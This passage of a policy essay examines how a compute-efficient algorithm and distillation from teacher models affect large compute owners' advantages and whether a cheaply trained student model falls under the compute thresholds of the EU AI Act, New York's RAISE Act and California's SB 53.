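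The rule can slow the arrival of better teacher models, but it can't withdraw existing ones. It is also badly suited to stopping an efficient algorithm, because a week on 32 chips is hardly a significant amount of computing power for a data centre, and a company could buy or borrow that many chips without renting any abroad.

Full access to their own models' weights and outputs gives large compute owners only a somewhat better teacher, since outsiders have the same access to open-weight models. The owners may gain more from their customers. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that companies with closed models could pull ahead by using feedback from users directly in reinforcement learning. Outsiders can't download this feedback, and an algorithm that learns continually from experience would make it more valuable.

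Compute for experiments could be a much larger advantage. An owner with 10²⁶ FLOP could try ten thousand versions of a training run that takes 10²² FLOP, while the small team could run only one. Open-weight models don't change this ratio, and the chip rule makes it worse for Chinese developers. Pilz and colleagues add that large companies attract leading researchers and that several design their own chips, which they can use earlier and more cheaply than outsiders. These advantages matter less if small experiments are enough to find the algorithm, as Byrnes expects. A team with 10²² FLOP could run a thousand tests of 10¹⁹ FLOP each, so a lack of good ideas would limit it more than a lack of chips.

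The most durable advantage is the ability to run many copies. Suppose one copy of the new system needs one chip. An owner with 100,000 chips can run 100,000 copies, and a team with ten chips can run ten, even if both have the same model. The owner could set the copies to work on improving the algorithm, which might extend the lead further. Better open-weight models wouldn't reduce this advantage, and the chip rule would increase it over Chinese companies. But 10,000 teams with ten chips each could run 100,000 copies between them. The owner would have more power than any one of these teams but couldn't control what they do.

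### Before and after the algorithm spreads

Experiments and unreleased models help a company make the breakthrough first. Once others know the algorithm, experiments matter less, and the company's influence depends mainly on how many copies it can run.

An owner who finds the algorithm can keep it secret for a while, but the lag between published models is a poor guide to how long. DeepSeek's R1, for example, came fourteen months after OpenAI's prototype of a reasoning model. Pilz and colleagues note that methods now spread mostly through leaks, parallel discoveries and employees who change jobs. A learning rule simple enough to explain on a whiteboard would be unusually easy to take to another company. A student's weights are easier to guard than an idea, but a thief who copied them would have the finished system without training anything.

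If a small team or a university finds the algorithm, it may never be secret, because the researchers could publish it and give it to everyone at once. Large compute owners would still have the fastest route to a very strong version, even though they did not make the discovery, because they could apply the algorithm to the best teacher models on the largest clusters.

Pilz and colleagues think governments can use the time between a dangerous discovery and its spread to prepare. Large compute owners could share what they know, and use their stronger models to find and fix software vulnerabilities before weaker models can exploit them. This approach may not work against biological agents, because even a very capable model might not find a cure for one that a weaker model helped design. An owner that slows down to make its own system safe would also lose some of its lead.

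### A cheap student under European rules

Most rules for advanced AI use training compute to decide which models to cover. For example, a teacher with 200 billion weights might be trained on 25 trillion tokens, using about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A student with 8 billion weights might then be trained from that teacher on 208 billion tokens, using about 10²² FLOP.

The EU's AI Act sets two levels of duties for companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe. They must all document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. If a model poses "systemic risk", the company must also test it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it decides which models belong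 at each level. They aren't binding, but according to the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, they guide its enforcement, which has included the power to impose fines since 2 August 2026.

A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) still gave this threshold in July 2026. The student used a tenth of that, or 10²² FLOP. The Commission's example of a model outside the rules is a language model trained with exactly 10²² FLOP that can't do a wide range of tasks. According to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, the draft guidelines had set the threshold at 10²² FLOP, so the student would have been right at the threshold.

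The threshold for systemic risk is 10²⁵ FLOP. Toward this threshold, the Commission counts nearly all compute that contributes to the model's abilities, rather than only the compute that directly changes its weights, as it does for the lower threshold. The total for systemic risk therefore depends on how the student learned from its teacher.

If the student learned by distillation, the compute used to train the teacher doesn't count, because the Commission explicitly leaves it out. The compute used to generate private training text does count, including text that the developer throws away. With two operations per weight for each token, generating the student's 208 billion tokens takes

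2 × (200 × 10⁹) × (208 × 10⁹) = 8.3 × 10²² FLOP

This is eight times the compute used to train the student, but the total is 9.3 × 10²², less than a hundredth of the threshold. To reach 10²⁵, the developer would have to generate about 120 times as much text as the student used. If the developer published the text, none of this compute would count, because the Commission also leaves out public synthetic data, which it says may be indistinguishable from other public data. A developer who bought the text through a paid service might not know the teacher's size and so could only guess at the total.

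With weight transfer, however, the student's total is 3.001 × 10²⁵ FLOP, three times the threshold, because the Commission includes the compute behind any weights that a new model starts from. A student that kept all 200 billion weights could train on about 8 billion tokens with its own 10²² FLOP, which is within the range of the conversions described earlier that used less compute.

But under another part of the guidelines, someone who modifies another company's model normally becomes responsible for the result only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. Here that threshold would be 10²⁵ FLOP, a thousand times what the student's developer used. It is unclear which part applies when an outsider copies old weights into a new design and trains them with a new algorithm. The outsider probably has no duties if this is a modification, and probably has all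 of them if it is a new model. If the teacher's own developer does the work, the student counts as a later stage of the same model, and the existing duties continue.

The one-third rule is based on the expectation that modifications using little compute change a model only slightly, and a much more efficient algorithm would make that expectation wrong. The Commission could still respond, because it treats compute only as an indicator of whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or risk. In exceptional cases, a model trained with less than 10²³ FLOP can count as general-purpose if it performs a wide range of tasks competently. A model that matches the most advanced ones poses systemic risk whatever its compute, and the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel.

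So the student could fall under the strictest European rules if it were good enough. However, the duty to notify the Commission currently depends on compute, so a developer who trained the student with little compute wouldn't have to report it in advance. The Commission might not find out about it until it was on the market.

### New York and California

According to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026), the first version of New York's RAISE Act covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and models distilled from them if the compute for the distillation cost more than $5 million. The distillation rule would not have covered the student, because its teacher used less than a third of 10²⁶ operations and its own training would cost only about $56,000, even at a high estimate of $10 per chip-hour. The law also defined distillation as using a larger model to train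 a smaller one with similar or equivalent capabilities, which doesn't obviously describe a student that surpasses its teacher.

Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that an amendment to the RAISE Act removed the distillation rule, along with a minimum training cost. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train.

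California's SB 53 uses the same definition, according to the unofficial copy in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). Both laws count compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes the developer makes to an earlier model. Neither definition mentions synthetic data or a teacher's compute. The student's totals are as follows.

| How the student learned from its teacher | Counted towards the EU's 10²⁵ | Counted towards 10²⁶ in New York and California |
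|---|---|---|
| Copied weights | 3.001 × 10²⁵ | 3.001 × 10²⁵ at most |
| The teacher's probabilities, or private text it generated | about 9.3 × 10²² | 10²² |
| Published text that the teacher generated | 10²² | 10²² |

The student is therefore outside both American laws, however it learned. A larger teacher might not change this. If an outsider spent 10²² FLOP converting a model that had taken 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, the result would seem to be a frontier model, since the original training counts. But the outsider might not be a frontier developer, because both laws define one as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to reach the frontier threshold when training the model, and the outsider used only a tiny part of that. The heaviest duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million,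 so most small teams would be exempt from those anyway.

Counting the teacher's compute in every case would make the rules too broad. Most distilled models are small and weaker than their teachers, but a simple shop chatbot would be put in the same class as the most powerful models. It would also do nothing about Byrnes's scenario, because a system trained from scratch with 10²² FLOP has no teacher. The thresholds fail to cover the student mainly because they assume that a dangerous model needs a lot of compute. When a developer copies the weights of a model that is already covered, that inheritance gives regulators an additional basis for applying the rules, at least in Europe.

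California's legislators anticipated part of the problem in SB 53, which includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risks in the future and may then require further legislation. The state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the law's definitions. It has to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can check. Developers can generally tell in advance if the law uses a compute threshold. A capability test would better cover an efficient student, but its developer might not know the result until after training.
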